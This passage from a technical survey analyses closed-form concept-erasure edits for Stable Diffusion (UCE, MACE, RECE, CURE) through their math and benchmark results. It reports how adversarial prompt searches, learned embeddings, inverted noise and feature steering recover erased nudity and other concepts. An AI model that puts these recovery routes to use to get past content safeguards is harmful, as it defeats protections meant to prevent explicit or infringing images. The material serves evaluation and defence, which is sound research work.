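To remove the residual, Chen and colleagues turn the goal into an exact requirement, $Wc=W_{\text{old}}c^*$, and look for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies it. For one target the solution is the plain edit with $\lambda=0$:

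$$Tx=x+\frac{c\cdot x}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,(c^*-c)$$

In the toy example, the target now maps exactly to $(0,1,0)$. The paraphrase maps to $(0,\,0.28,\,0.96)$, compared with $(0.03,\,0.25,\,0.96)$ under the ordinary edit. Matching the target phrase exactly barely changes the result for the paraphrase, so the residual on the target phrase can't be the reason paraphrases get through.

Chen and colleagues are right that a complex prompt has embeddings unlike those in the edit, but the exact requirement does not correct this mismatch. Their method also edits the text encoder layer by layer, starting with the first, and any improvement on complex prompts may come from those edits. Their main example of UCE's failure uses longer sentences that still contain the target word. This failure differs from missing a paraphrase, and the way the text encoder treats a word in context explains it better.

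### Other words carry the concept too

The embedding $c$ in the formula is the encoder's output for a word in the short phrase used for the edit. In a longer prompt, the same word has a somewhat different embedding, and its meaning also reaches the padding. Yu and colleagues explain that CLIP's encoder lacks the mask that language networks normally use to keep content out of the padding. In a prompt of five one-token words, the end marker and its copies fill the 71 positions after the last word.

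Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads prompts with copies of the end marker, which gives the marker extra weight. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that the copies' embeddings are nearly identical to the first end marker's. Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads with a neutral token instead, and its padding embeddings form a separate cluster.

*Padding Tone* (2025) measures how well a single end marker can replace the whole prompt. With everything else masked, pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 had an average CLIP score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. For the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the scores were 0.30 and 0.34. The marker is so informative because CLIP was trained by comparing each picture with the text encoder's output at this position, which taught the encoder to gather the meaning of the whole caption there.

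A prompt can therefore produce an object even when the object's own word contributes nothing. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the embedding of the final end marker, and the model still generated a puppy. The attention maps of other words in the prompt also showed traces of the object, so their method edits the surrounding words as well as the target.

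The same observation exposes the gap in a theorem that seems to guarantee perfect erasure. Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, considers a word $w$ with embedding $e_w$ and a neutral word $u$ with embedding $e_u$. Suppose that after the edit

$$W_ke_w=W_ke_u,\qquad W_ve_w=W_ve_u$$

in every cross-attention layer and head and at every denoising step. The theorem states that for any prompt $p$ containing $w$, the edited model then produces images with the same probabilities as the original model does for $p_u$, the prompt with $u$ in place of $w$. The proof goes layer by layer and step by step. Every attention score and value that involves $w$ equals the one for $u$, so the two denoising processes never diverge.

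The proof treats $e_w$ as a fixed vector that belongs to the word, and it assumes that swapping $w$ for $u$ leaves the rest of the prompt's embeddings as they were. Neither is true of CLIP's encoder. If $e_j(p)$ stands for the embedding at position $j$ of prompt $p$, a sufficient condition for the conclusion is

$$W\,e_j(p)=W_{\text{old}}\,e_j(p_u)\quad\text{for every position } j \text{ and every prompt } p \text{ containing } w$$

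for both the keys and the values. The theorem's premise covers only the position of $w$, and only in one context. At later positions $e_j(p)$ and $e_j(p_u)$ differ, because the encoder has already mixed $w$ into one and $u$ into the other. At earlier positions they are equal, but the edited matrix may give them new outputs. No single matrix is likely to meet the condition for all prompts, since the encoder is a nonlinear network and the difference between $e_j(p)$ and $e_j(p_u)$ changes with the sentence.

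The premise also compares two outputs of the edited matrix without considering the neutral word's old output. Carter's own closed-form update removes the direction $e_w-e_u$, so when the two embeddings have equal length, both words end up halfway between their old outputs. In the toy example, target and replacement would both land on $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. The outputs match, but half of the target remains, and it is now in the neutral word's output too. UCE avoids this problem by fitting the target's new output to the replacement's old output.

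It is less clear how much of UCE's weakness comes from this leakage. In *STEDiff*, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies for the view that the padding embeddings are too entangled for anyone to change one concept in isolation. UCE's results on characters do not support such a strong claim. After the Pikachu edit, Moon and colleagues' detector found the character in only 0.8% of images from prompts that named it, although the padding in those prompts must have carried traces of the name. Either the edit redirects the padding too, because its embeddings also overlap with the target, or the traces are too weak to produce the character once its name has lost its effect.

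Leakage probably matters more when the rest of the prompt supports the concept, as in the Van Gogh prompts that also described his motifs or brushwork. With nudity, the rest of the prompt may be enough to produce the concept even without the explicit term. *TEA* (2026), which presents a method for retraining the text encoder, tests creating its safe captions by deleting the explicit term from the unsafe ones. The shortened captions were not always clearly safe, because the scene they described could still be correlated with nudity.

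Such a prompt doesn't contain the erased word, so nothing has leaked from that word into the rest of the prompt. The concept comes from associations that the image generator learned between descriptions of ordinary scenes and the pictures paired with them in its training data. An edit that begins with the embedding of "nudity" can affect these prompts only if their embeddings happen to overlap with it. A character such as Pikachu has few associations of this kind, and nearly every prompt that produces it contains its name.

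### How well six phrases represent a concept

Moon and colleagues tested whether a few phrases can represent every wording of a concept. They compared text embeddings with cross-attention activations, which are the outputs $o$ that the cross-attention layers pass to the rest of the U-Net. Unlike the text embeddings, the activations change with the image, the layer and the step.

For each concept, the researchers wrote six short anchor prompts, such as the name alone, "a photo of" the name and "a portrait of" the name. For artists, they used phrases such as "painting by" followed by the name. The text version of the test used one vector per anchor. For the activation version, they ran the image generator on each anchor for 10 steps from each of 10 starting noises. They averaged the activations at each step over all locations in the picture, which gave 600 vectors per concept.

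They then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of each set, keeping enough to account for 95% of the variation. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that separates one concept from others, in the space spanned by these directions. The positive examples were the six anchors, and the 54 negative examples were the same six phrases for each of nine other concepts in the same category. They tested the probe on natural prompts for the target from the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark that were not used in training, and measured its recall, the share of these prompts it correctly classified.

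| Source of the directions | Vectors | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 6 | 10.7% | 16.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| Activations | 6 | 58.0% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| Activations | 600 | 58.8% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 65.8% |

With the same six anchors, using activations identified more than five times as many prompts as using text embeddings. The number of vectors hardly matters, since six randomly chosen activations did almost as well as all 600. The most likely explanation is that differently worded prompts for one concept are far apart as text embeddings but closer together in the U-Net's activations as it generates an image.

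The U-Net receives the prompt only through the text embeddings, so any information about the prompt in its activations was already in those embeddings. The low recall shows that six short phrases do not identify the right directions in text space, not that the embeddings lack the concept. More varied phrases or a nonlinear classifier might do better.

Recall also doesn't measure false positives. A probe that accepted every prompt would have a recall of 100%, and Moon and colleagues do not report how often either probe wrongly accepted prompts for other concepts. The activation probe may be more accurate, or it may just accept more prompts of every kind.

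The probe does not predict where UCE fails. Its text recall was lowest for celebrities, at 9.3%, yet UCE left the celebrities in only 0.2% of images from the same benchmark. The probe missed most of these prompts even though they contain the celebrities' names and UCE's edit is also computed from text embeddings. This is probably because the probe reduces each prompt to a single vector, which mixes the name with the rest of the sentence, while UCE acts on each position separately, including the one that holds the name. The test also left out nudity, the concept for which rewording matters most.

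An experiment that changes the edit itself is better evidence. Moon and colleagues built CASE, a closed-form method that removes directions found in the activations, and then ran it with directions from text embeddings instead. The target proportion, averaged over the categories, rose from 13.9% to 39.2%, while retention barely changed, from 60.6% to 61.3%. For this kind of edit, directions from the activations work much better than directions from the text embeddings of the same phrases.

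### The concept is still in the model

A picture without the erased concept does not prove that the model has lost it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) observes that a model also draws a coherent but unrelated picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. The paper distinguishes two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it, but can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, images of the concept become unlikely whatever the input. The linear-map argument implies that UCE is avoidance.

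Their tests on ten objects and three artistic styles agree. The table compares UCE with gradient ascent, a form of fine-tuning that directly lowers the probability of images of the concept. Each figure is the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept or, in the last row, unrelated concepts that the edit should have preserved.

| Test | UCE | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
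| The prompt names the concept | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| A search optimises the input embedding | 71.2% | 0.6% |
| The model finishes an image after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7% | 1.1% |
| The model finishes an image after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1% | 3.2% |
| The prompt names an unrelated concept | 75.0% | 52.2% |

In the tests with unfinished images, the original model ran the first steps and the edited model ran the rest. The original model scored 78.0% when it ran every step. After ten steps the image is still mostly noise, but the UCE model completed it almost as often as the original did, as one would expect from a network whose self-attention and other layers have not changed.

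After erasure by gradient ascent, an optimised embedding or a half-made picture brought the concept back in at most 3.2% of images. This answers much of the objection that these aids supply the concept themselves, so that the model needs no knowledge of its own. But gradient ascent also damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated things, so part of its resistance may reflect general damage rather than the precise removal of a concept. A further test, in which the models filled in a missing part of a picture, is less informative because the classifier also saw the part that the researchers had supplied. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7% on this test.

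Moon and colleagues optimised an input embedding against a UCE model with nudity erased, and NudeNet detected nudity in 51.4% of attempts. Lu and colleagues did not test nudity.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to inputs other than text, using ten everyday categories of animals and vehicles. With ordinary prompts naming the object, a detector found it in 96.1% of the unedited model's images and 18.5% of UCE's. UCE's rate rose to 36.9% with adversarial prompts, and to 90.4% with embeddings that the researchers learned from pictures of the object, using the edited model.

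For embeddings learned on the original model instead, the rate was only 35.7%. The linear map may explain this. An embedding that works well in the original model probably overlaps with the target, so $T$ redirects it as it would the word. Learning the embedding on the edited model can avoid this because $T$ is already in place during training.

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng and colleagues also took a picture of the object, worked backwards to a starting noise from which the model could recreate it, and then generated an image from that noise with an empty prompt. The object reappeared in about 95% of UCE's images. This figure, the most striking in the paper, is weaker evidence than it looks, because running the same process backwards and then forwards will roughly restore almost any picture, whether or not the model can draw its subject unaided. The learned embeddings are a better test because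 they supply far less of the picture. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image but do not fully erase the concept. For UCE, that conclusion is consistent with how the formula works.

Researchers can also look for the concept inside the network. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They found features that responded to the concept in the original model and responded less after the edit. They then strengthened these features in the edited model, without changing its weights or the prompt, and compared the result with strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount.

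In the UCE model with nudity erased, the detector found nudity in 59% of test images with the selected features and in 5% with the random ones. Objects returned even more often. Cats, for example, appeared in 76% of images with the selected features and in none with the random ones. Styles and characters mostly did not return. Van Gogh's style appeared in 15% of images, Ernst Ludwig Kirchner's in 6%, and Monet's style and Pikachu in none, although Seurat's style returned in 78%. Across six erasure methods, the selected features restored objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations of method and concept, but styles, characters and logos in only 14 of 39.

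These rates are probably too high. Shi and colleagues made some design choices after seeing test results, and the figures above come from whichever of two versions of the test worked better. In a new test on cats with the procedure fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for random features. Some of the detections were only fragments, such as fur without an animal. People who judged another sample of the cat images accepted 10 of 20 as showing the cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

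The features also add information, because their values come from the original model, and they can produce the concept even when the prompt does not describe it. The experiment therefore shows that the edited network still responds to signals for nudity and objects, but not how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the signal. The low rates for styles and characters also do not prove that those concepts were removed, since changing activations at other layers or along other features might have produced them. UCE left the weights outside the key and value projections unchanged for both Pikachu and nudity.

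## Repairing the edit by erasing what it missed

When an edit misses something, a developer can keep the least-squares formula and give it more embeddings to redirect. Two methods from 2024 do this. MACE redirects the words that accompany the target phrase, because they carry some of its meaning. RECE computes an embedding that still produces the concept in the edited model, redirects that too, and repeats.

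### Editing the words around the target phrase

Lu and colleagues built MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) after finding that a model could draw a puppy without the embedding of "puppy". MACE begins with a closed-form edit that uses different pairs of embeddings from UCE's. Take a prompt about an airplane and the same prompt with "sky" in place of "airplane". For each of the other words, let $e^f$ be its embedding beside "airplane" and $e^g$ its embedding beside "sky". The edit minimises

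$$\sum_i\lVert We_i^f-W_{\text{old}}e_i^g\rVert^2+\mu\sum_{P}\lVert We_j-W_{\text{old}}e_j\rVert^2$$

This is UCE's objective with $e^f$ as the target and $e^g$ as the replacement, so the solution has the same form. The protected embeddings come from COCO captions by default. In CLIP's text encoder, a word's embedding depends only on that word and the ones before it, so the words before "airplane" have the same embeddings in both prompts. The edit therefore redirects only the words after "airplane". It leaves out "airplane" itself to avoid affecting other concepts that share the word.

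*TRCE* (2025) applies a similar edit to the end markers. In one test, the researchers removed the influence of all but one or two of a prompt's end markers, and those were enough to bring nudity back. Since the end markers in a prompt have similar embeddings, the method edits only the first.

MACE handles the target phrase itself by training. For each concept it trains a small adapter (a LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each key and value projection. The original model first draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks where the concept appears. Training then lowers the target phrase's attention weights in those regions, typically over 50 steps. It concentrates on the later part of denoising, because the early part determines only the rough layout. Changing the early part to erase one celebrity could also damage the model's images of others with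 the same first name.

A final closed-form step merges the adapters. It treats each adapter's outputs for its own phrase as goals in a new least-squares problem, and finds one matrix that fits them all. The first and last steps of MACE are therefore closed-form, but most of the erasing happens in the training between them. Lu and colleagues showed this by erasing 100 celebrities with different versions of the method and checking the pictures with a face recogniser:

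| Version | Erased people recognised | Other people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First closed-form step only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With adapters, merged by a weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, merged by the closed-form step | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full MACE, with training focused on later denoising | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The first step edits the words surrounding a person's name but not the name itself, so it is unsurprising that this step alone leaves two thirds of the erased people recognisable. The table doesn't include a version with adapters but no first step, so it doesn't show how much the first step contributes to the full method.

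MACE works better on synonyms than UCE. Lu and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time, then prompted for three synonyms of each, such as "aircraft" and "jet" for airplane. A classifier still recognised the object in 10.5% of the synonym images with MACE, 23.2% with UCE and 83.6% before any edit. UCE's rate ranged from 2.6% for cats to 50% for trucks and airplanes. The comparison is probably biased towards MACE, because Lu and colleagues chose MACE's ridge weight separately for each class, from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for cats, but ran UCE with its recommended settings.

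To remove nudity, MACE erased four related terms and replaced them with a phrase for a clothed person. NudeNet then found 111 exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts, compared with 182 for UCE and 743 for the unedited model. The CLIP score on COCO fell from 31.3 to 29.4 with MACE and to 30.9 with UCE. Later measurements also suggest that MACE can damage other concepts more than UCE does. In *PEAK* (2026), erasing Snoopy left the character in 0.38% of images with either method, but accuracy on other concepts was 95.1% with UCE and 53.1% with MACE. For Van Gogh, MACE preserved slightly more than UCE and erased slightly less.

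### Computing an embedding that still works

RECE (Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure), the method of Gong and colleagues, needs no training. It starts from a UCE model and looks for an embedding $c'$ that gives the edited matrices the same outputs as the target $c$ gave the original ones. With $i$ running over all 32 key and value projections, the objective is

$$\min_{c'}\;\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\gamma\lVert c'\rVert^2$$

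This time the matrices are fixed and the embedding is the unknown. The second term, the regulariser, penalises long embeddings. Setting the derivative with respect to $c'$ to zero gives

$$c'=\Big(\gamma I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c$$

Without the regulariser, UCE multiplies every matrix by the same linear map $T$. If $T$ has an inverse, the embedding $c'=T^{-1}c$ reproduces the target's old keys and values exactly in every layer.

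In the three-dimensional example, the edit turned the target $(1,0,0)$ into $(0.09,\,0.91,\,0)$. The derived embedding without the regulariser is $(11,\,-10,\,0)$. Its first number must be 11 because the edited matrix keeps only one eleventh of it, and the $-10$ cancels the replacement that the matrix would otherwise add. With $\gamma=0.1$, the derived embedding shrinks to about $(0.50,\,-0.41,\,0)$. The edited matrix maps this to $(0.05,\,0.04,\,0)$, a faint copy of the target mixed with some of the replacement. The regulariser degraded the output less in Stable Diffusion, where the regularised embedding still made the UCE model produce nude images.

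RECE then works as follows:

1. Erase the target phrases with UCE.
2. For each target embedding $c$, compute $c'$ from the original and current matrices.
3. Repeat the closed-form edit on the current matrices, with $c'$ in place of $c$ and the same replacement and protected set.
4. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is complete.

The regulariser is there to protect unrelated images, which deteriorated badly when Gong and colleagues erased $c'$ without it. One reason why a long embedding can do damage is that its length acts as a weight in the least-squares sum. Write $c'=su$, where $u$ has length 1, and let $g$ be the output that the edit should give it. Then

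$$\lVert Wc'-g\rVert^2=s^2\,\lVert Wu-g/s\rVert^2$$

An embedding ten times as long counts a hundred times as much, so it can outweigh protected phrases and ordinary words that overlap with it. A zero embedding leaves the matrix unchanged.

Gong and colleagues prove that erasing a zero embedding does no harm, but this doesn't imply their conclusion that erasing shorter embeddings does less harm than erasing longer ones. In the toy example, with a ridge weight of 0.1 and no protected phrases, erasing $(11,-10,0)$ moves the output for the neighbour $p$ by 0.04, while erasing the much shorter $(0.50,-0.41,0)$ moves it by 0.56. Erasing the long embedding does little damage here because the first edit had already made the matrix nearly unresponsive in that direction.

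The better argument for the regulariser is experimental. As Gong and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0 towards 1, images generated from COCO captions generally matched the captions better and stayed closer to the original model's images. The number of exposed body parts on I2P did not rise steadily, so a stronger regulariser did not always weaken the erasure.

### What RECE gained

Gong and colleagues tested RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID in this table compares COCO images with those from the unedited model. The three rows above the last one show attack success rates for nudity.

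| Measure | UCE | RECE | Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed body parts on I2P | 186 | 66 | 95 |
| FID | 1.82 | 2.82 | 7.87 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 79.6% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| P4D | 80.3% | 64.8% | 60.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 33.1% | 13.4% | 25.4% |
| Editing time | 1.2 s | 3.4 s | 1,400 s |

RECE removed almost two thirds of the exposed body parts that UCE had left, while raising FID slightly and adding about two seconds of computation. It was also about as resistant to attack as Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the whole U-Net. But UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, which both search using the edited model's weights, still succeeded in about two thirds of attempts. Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't need access to the model, succeeded far less often.

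RECE's extra rounds erase female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity because its derived embeddings imitate the word "nudity", which the original model depicts as almost entirely female. Given that word alone, the original model produced 89 exposed female body parts and one male part in 60 images. On I2P, RECE reduced female parts from UCE's 37 to 8, but male parts only from 27 to 10.

For objects, the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased class fell from 2.6% with UCE to 0.3% with RECE. Gong and colleagues ran a single extra round on only five of the ten classes, since UCE had already reached zero on the rest. For garbage trucks, the hardest class to erase, RECE reduced recognition from 14.8% to zero, but accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.7% to 65.4%.

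### When the derived embeddings run out

To decide when to stop, Gong and colleagues generated an image from the derived embedding before each round of erasure. The images showed nudity in the first three rounds but not in the fourth and fifth. They used the model from the end of the third round because further erasure would damage other images for no apparent benefit.

The attack success rates of about 65% show that there was still more to erase. RECE looks for one embedding that reproduces the keys and values of one word, but the U-Net can draw nudity from many other embeddings, and a real prompt supplies 77 embeddings whose effects can combine.

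The regulariser can also prevent the search from finding an embedding that still works. As long as the combined linear map has an inverse, an exact solution exists after any number of rounds. In the toy example, after RECE erases $(0.50,-0.41,0)$, the embedding $(-4.3,\,33.5,\,0)$ still reproduces the target's original output, but the regularised formula doesn't return this embedding because its norm is too large. An image without nudity in the fourth round therefore shows only that this search has stopped finding a usable embedding.

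Searches that learn from pictures still find usable inputs. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a different group, Lu and colleagues, ran RECE through the same tests of objects and styles as UCE:

| Test | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt names the concept | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a prompt | 26.8% | 7.2% |
| A search optimises the input embedding | 71.2% | 58.2% |
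| The model finishes an image after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7% | 36.5% |
| The model finishes an image after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1% | 45.4% |
| The program adds extra noise at every step | 21.9% | 13.0% |

The extra rounds helped most against adversarial prompts and much less against learned embeddings. The test with extra noise is useful because it supplies neither an optimised input nor part of a picture. The added noise can take generation further from its usual path, and the researchers make several attempts and keep the image that best matches the concept. After editing with RECE, the model still produced the erased concept in 13.0% of cases.

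### Later measurements of both repairs

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, attacked models from which UCE, MACE or RECE had erased nudity. They judged the images with NudeNet and with their own stricter rule. That rule combines NudeNet with a vision-language model and counts only clearly recognisable explicit anatomy. Each cell gives the success rate by NudeNet, then by the stricter rule.

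| Attack | Unedited | UCE | MACE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 100% / 39.8% | 78.9% / 7.7% | 81.7% / 7.7% | 63.4% / 2.1% |
| P4D | 100% / 40.7% | 76.1% / 7.0% | 75.4% / 5.6% | 66.2% / 2.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 96.8% / 70.5% | 29.5% / 8.4% | 6.3% / 0.0% | 10.5% / 0.0% |
| Learned embedding | 32.4% / 3.5% | 49.3% / 14.8% | 50.0% / 17.6% | 66.9% / 21.8% |
| Starting noise recovered from a picture | 100% / 42.4% | 97.5% / 41.5% | 93.2% / 43.2% | 93.2% / 41.5% |

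The NudeNet figures for RECE are close to those Gong and colleagues reported, which is good evidence that their results hold up. All three edits do much better against the prompt searches when images are judged by the stricter rule. That rule has some support because it raised no false alarms on 83 labelled images, but it missed four of the 19 that showed explicit nudity, and the researchers had chosen its thresholds on those same images. By this rule, RECE usually stops prompt searches from recovering explicit nudity, although NudeNet still detects something in most cases.

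Neither judge's results support the idea that RECE has removed the concept. Learned embeddings succeeded more often against RECE than against UCE, although RECE was designed to erase embeddings that bring the concept back. This ranking is uncertain, because the same attack succeeded least often on the unedited model and RECE did better than UCE in the earlier test on objects and styles. In the last row, which uses no text, all three edited models score almost the same as the unedited one, though this test has the same weakness as the similar one in *M-ErasureBench*.

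*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* checks whether harmless images are still relevant to their prompts. A vision-language model sorts each image into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant (which includes images with no recognisable person). On 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, it classed none of RECE's images as fully unsafe, compared with 49.4% of UCE's. But it classed 45.6% of RECE's images as not relevant, compared with 3.8% of UCE's. On 151 P4D prompts, 28.5% of RECE's images were not relevant and 1.3% were fully unsafe. RECE therefore often removes the person along with the nudity, and a detector of exposed body parts would count that as a success.

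A newer repair, *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026), uses example pictures of the concept to train an embedding that restores it in the edited model. It then computes the embedding's value vector and subtracts the parts that lie along protected or already erased directions. If enough remains, it erases the remainder and searches again. This search can find embeddings unlike the target word, which RECE's formula is not designed to do, but it needs gradient training in every round. The method also does not erase an embedding when nearly all of its effect lies along protected directions, so it can stop after finding an embedding that still restores the concept.

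## Erasing a set of directions instead of a phrase

MACE and RECE improve a closed-form edit by adding embeddings to the list it redirects. Another approach describes the concept as a set of directions and removes whatever lies along them. The results depend mostly on where the directions come from. Directions taken from phrases that name the concept work poorly for nudity, and the best results so far come from directions measured inside the U-Net while it generates an image.

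### Removing a subspace

Take a few directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The vectors that some combination of them can produce form a subspace. The projection of a vector $x$ onto this subspace is the part of $x$ that lies in it:

$$Px=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot x)\,u_i,\qquad P=UU^\top$$

where the directions are the columns of $U$. Subtracting the projection leaves $(I-P)x$, which has no component along any of the directions.

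Singular value decomposition finds suitable directions for a concept. The embeddings of phrases for the concept form the columns of a matrix $C$, which factors as $C=U\Sigma V^\top$. The first column of $U$ is the unit vector whose squared dot products with the embeddings have the largest sum, and that sum is $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the first singular value. Each later column maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to all earlier columns. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the embeddings' squared lengths, so they show how much of the set each direction accounts for. A program can keep the leading directions and drop the rest.

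Removal is a limiting case of TIME's edit. If every target has the zero vector as its replacement, TIME's formula applies the following map to an embedding before the old weights:

$$T=I-\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,u_iu_i^\top$$

As $\lambda$ shrinks, every fraction approaches 1 and $T$ approaches $I-P$. Removal is therefore not inherently stronger than redirection. It affects a reworded prompt only if the prompt's embeddings have a component along the removed directions. Its advantage is that the developer can derive the directions from many examples without choosing a replacement for each.

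To protect other concepts, the developer builds a second subspace from phrases to keep. Let $P_F$ be the projection onto the target subspace and $P_R$ the projection onto the protected one. CURE and CASE both use the map

$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

$I-P_R$ first removes the part of a vector that lies in the protected subspace. $P_F$ then projects what is left onto the target subspace, and the map subtracts the result from the original vector. A vector inside the protected subspace doesn't change, because the first step leaves nothing to project.

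In the invented example from earlier sections, the target is $c=(1,0,0)$, the neighbour to protect is $p=(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ and the paraphrase is $g=(0.28,\,0,\,0.96)$.

| Embedding | Remove $c$ | Remove $c$, protect $p$ | Remove $c$ and $g$, protect $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target $c$ | (0, 0, 0) | (0.36, 0, 0) | (0.36, 0, 0.48) |
| Neighbour $p$ | (0, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Paraphrase $g$ | (0, 0, 0.96) | (0.56, 0, 0.96) | (0.56, 0, 0.75) |

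Protecting the neighbour weakens the erasure of the target. With one target direction and one protected direction, the target keeps a share of itself equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them, here $0.6^2=0.36$. Protection also moves the paraphrase towards the target, as it did with UCE. If the paraphrase is added to the target set, both it and the target become shorter copies of the neighbour, so the model would probably draw the neighbour. Whether the map catches a paraphrase therefore depends on the examples that define the subspaces.

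### CURE

Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *CURE*, build both subspaces from text embeddings. They run a few short phrases through the text encoder, such as "photo of" followed by the concept, and decompose the resulting token embeddings. They don't remove all directions equally, because some may reflect incidental features of the phrases. Each direction gets a weight that depends on $r_i$, its share of the total squared length:

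$$P_F=\sum_i f(r_i)\,u_iu_i^\top,\qquad f(r)=\frac{\alpha r}{(\alpha-1)r+1},\qquad r_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

The protected subspace gets weights of the same kind. The strength of the edit is set by $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ each weight equals the direction's share, and as $\alpha$ grows every weight approaches 1. With $\alpha=2$, the edit removes 67% of a direction that accounts for half the total, but 10% of one that accounts for a twentieth. With $\alpha=5$, these figures rise to 83% and 21%.

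Das Biswas and colleagues relate the weights to ridge regression, and a little algebra makes the connection exact:

$$f(r_i)=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma_j^2}$$

This is the fraction from TIME's formula, except that each direction has its own ridge weight, equal to the squared length in all other directions divided by $\alpha$. A concept with a single direction disappears completely, which would not happen with a fixed ridge weight.

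The researchers did not remove the whole subspace because, in a test on the word "cat", doing so eliminated the cat but also lowered a vision-language model's recognition of other concepts, such as tigers and dogs, to 52%. Recognition probably fell because phrases such as "photo of" contribute directions that many other prompts also use. With $\alpha=1$, the model still recognised the cat in 47% of images, and it recognised the other concepts in 96%. With $\alpha=2$ the figures were 8% and 94%, and with $\alpha=5$ they were 6% and 86%.

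The final edit multiplies $W_k$ and $W_v$ on the right by $E$, which takes about two seconds. For nudity, Das Biswas and colleagues used $\alpha=5$, no protected phrases and a single short prompt, "violence, nudity, harm". NudeNet found 11 exposed body parts in images from I2P prompts, compared with 66 for RECE and 646 for the unedited model. On Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts, the attack success rate was 1.3%, compared with 33.1% for UCE. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 28.1% of attempts against the edited model and 69.7% against the unedited model. Xiang and colleagues measured 100% for the unedited model, so this version of the attack seems to have been weaker.

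Another group got worse results with CURE. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) introduced CASE under its earlier name, PURE, and compared it with CURE and other methods. In the later version of the study, NudeNet detected nudity in 26.3% of images made from varied prompts after CURE's edit, compared with 37.7% before the edit and 19.6% after UCE's. On adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the figure for CURE was 59.2%, whereas its developers had reported 1.3%.

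Different test prompts are unlikely to explain the gap, since UCE's rates on Ring-A-Bell were much closer in the two papers, at 33.1% and 42.7%. The CURE edits probably differed, perhaps in their phrases or in $\alpha$. CURE was also weak on named concepts in the retest, where characters still appeared in 46.3% of images and celebrities in 48.2%. Until someone reconciles the two sets of results, the original figures are poor evidence that erasing directions derived from a short text prompt can stop reworded requests.

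The weighting formula also suggests that CURE erases each concept less thoroughly when it erases many at once. The shares $r_i$ add up to 1, so adding concepts reduces the share of each direction. With 100 equally strong directions and $\alpha=2$, the edit would remove only 2% of each. Moon and colleagues' measurements fit this prediction. The CLIP score between CURE's images and the erased concepts was 21.2 after one erasure, 25.6 after ten and 26.4 after 100, when the erased concepts scored slightly higher than the preserved ones. A developer could avoid this by computing the weights separately for each concept.

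### Double projections

Double projections use a subspace mainly for protection. Zhang and colleagues, whose lower bound on UCE's damage appeared earlier, object that a least-squares edit compromises between erasing the target and preserving everything else. They separate the two aims. With the protected embeddings as the columns of $C_0$, the change $\Delta$ must solve

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert(W_{\text{old}}+\Delta)c-W_{\text{old}}c^*\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta C_0=0$$

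The solution is the null-space edit described earlier, with the ridge weight set to zero. If there is only one target, its output then matches the replacement's exactly, as long as the target is not a combination of the protected embeddings.

The method uses its other projection to choose the replacement. The developer lists several harmless phrases, and $c^*$ becomes the combination of their embeddings closest to the target, which keeps the required change small. In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues instead gave each object one fixed replacement to compare the method directly with UCE. In a small test on the newer FLUX model, using "tower" and "factory" together instead of "factory" alone lowered recognition of erased churches from 12% to 3%.

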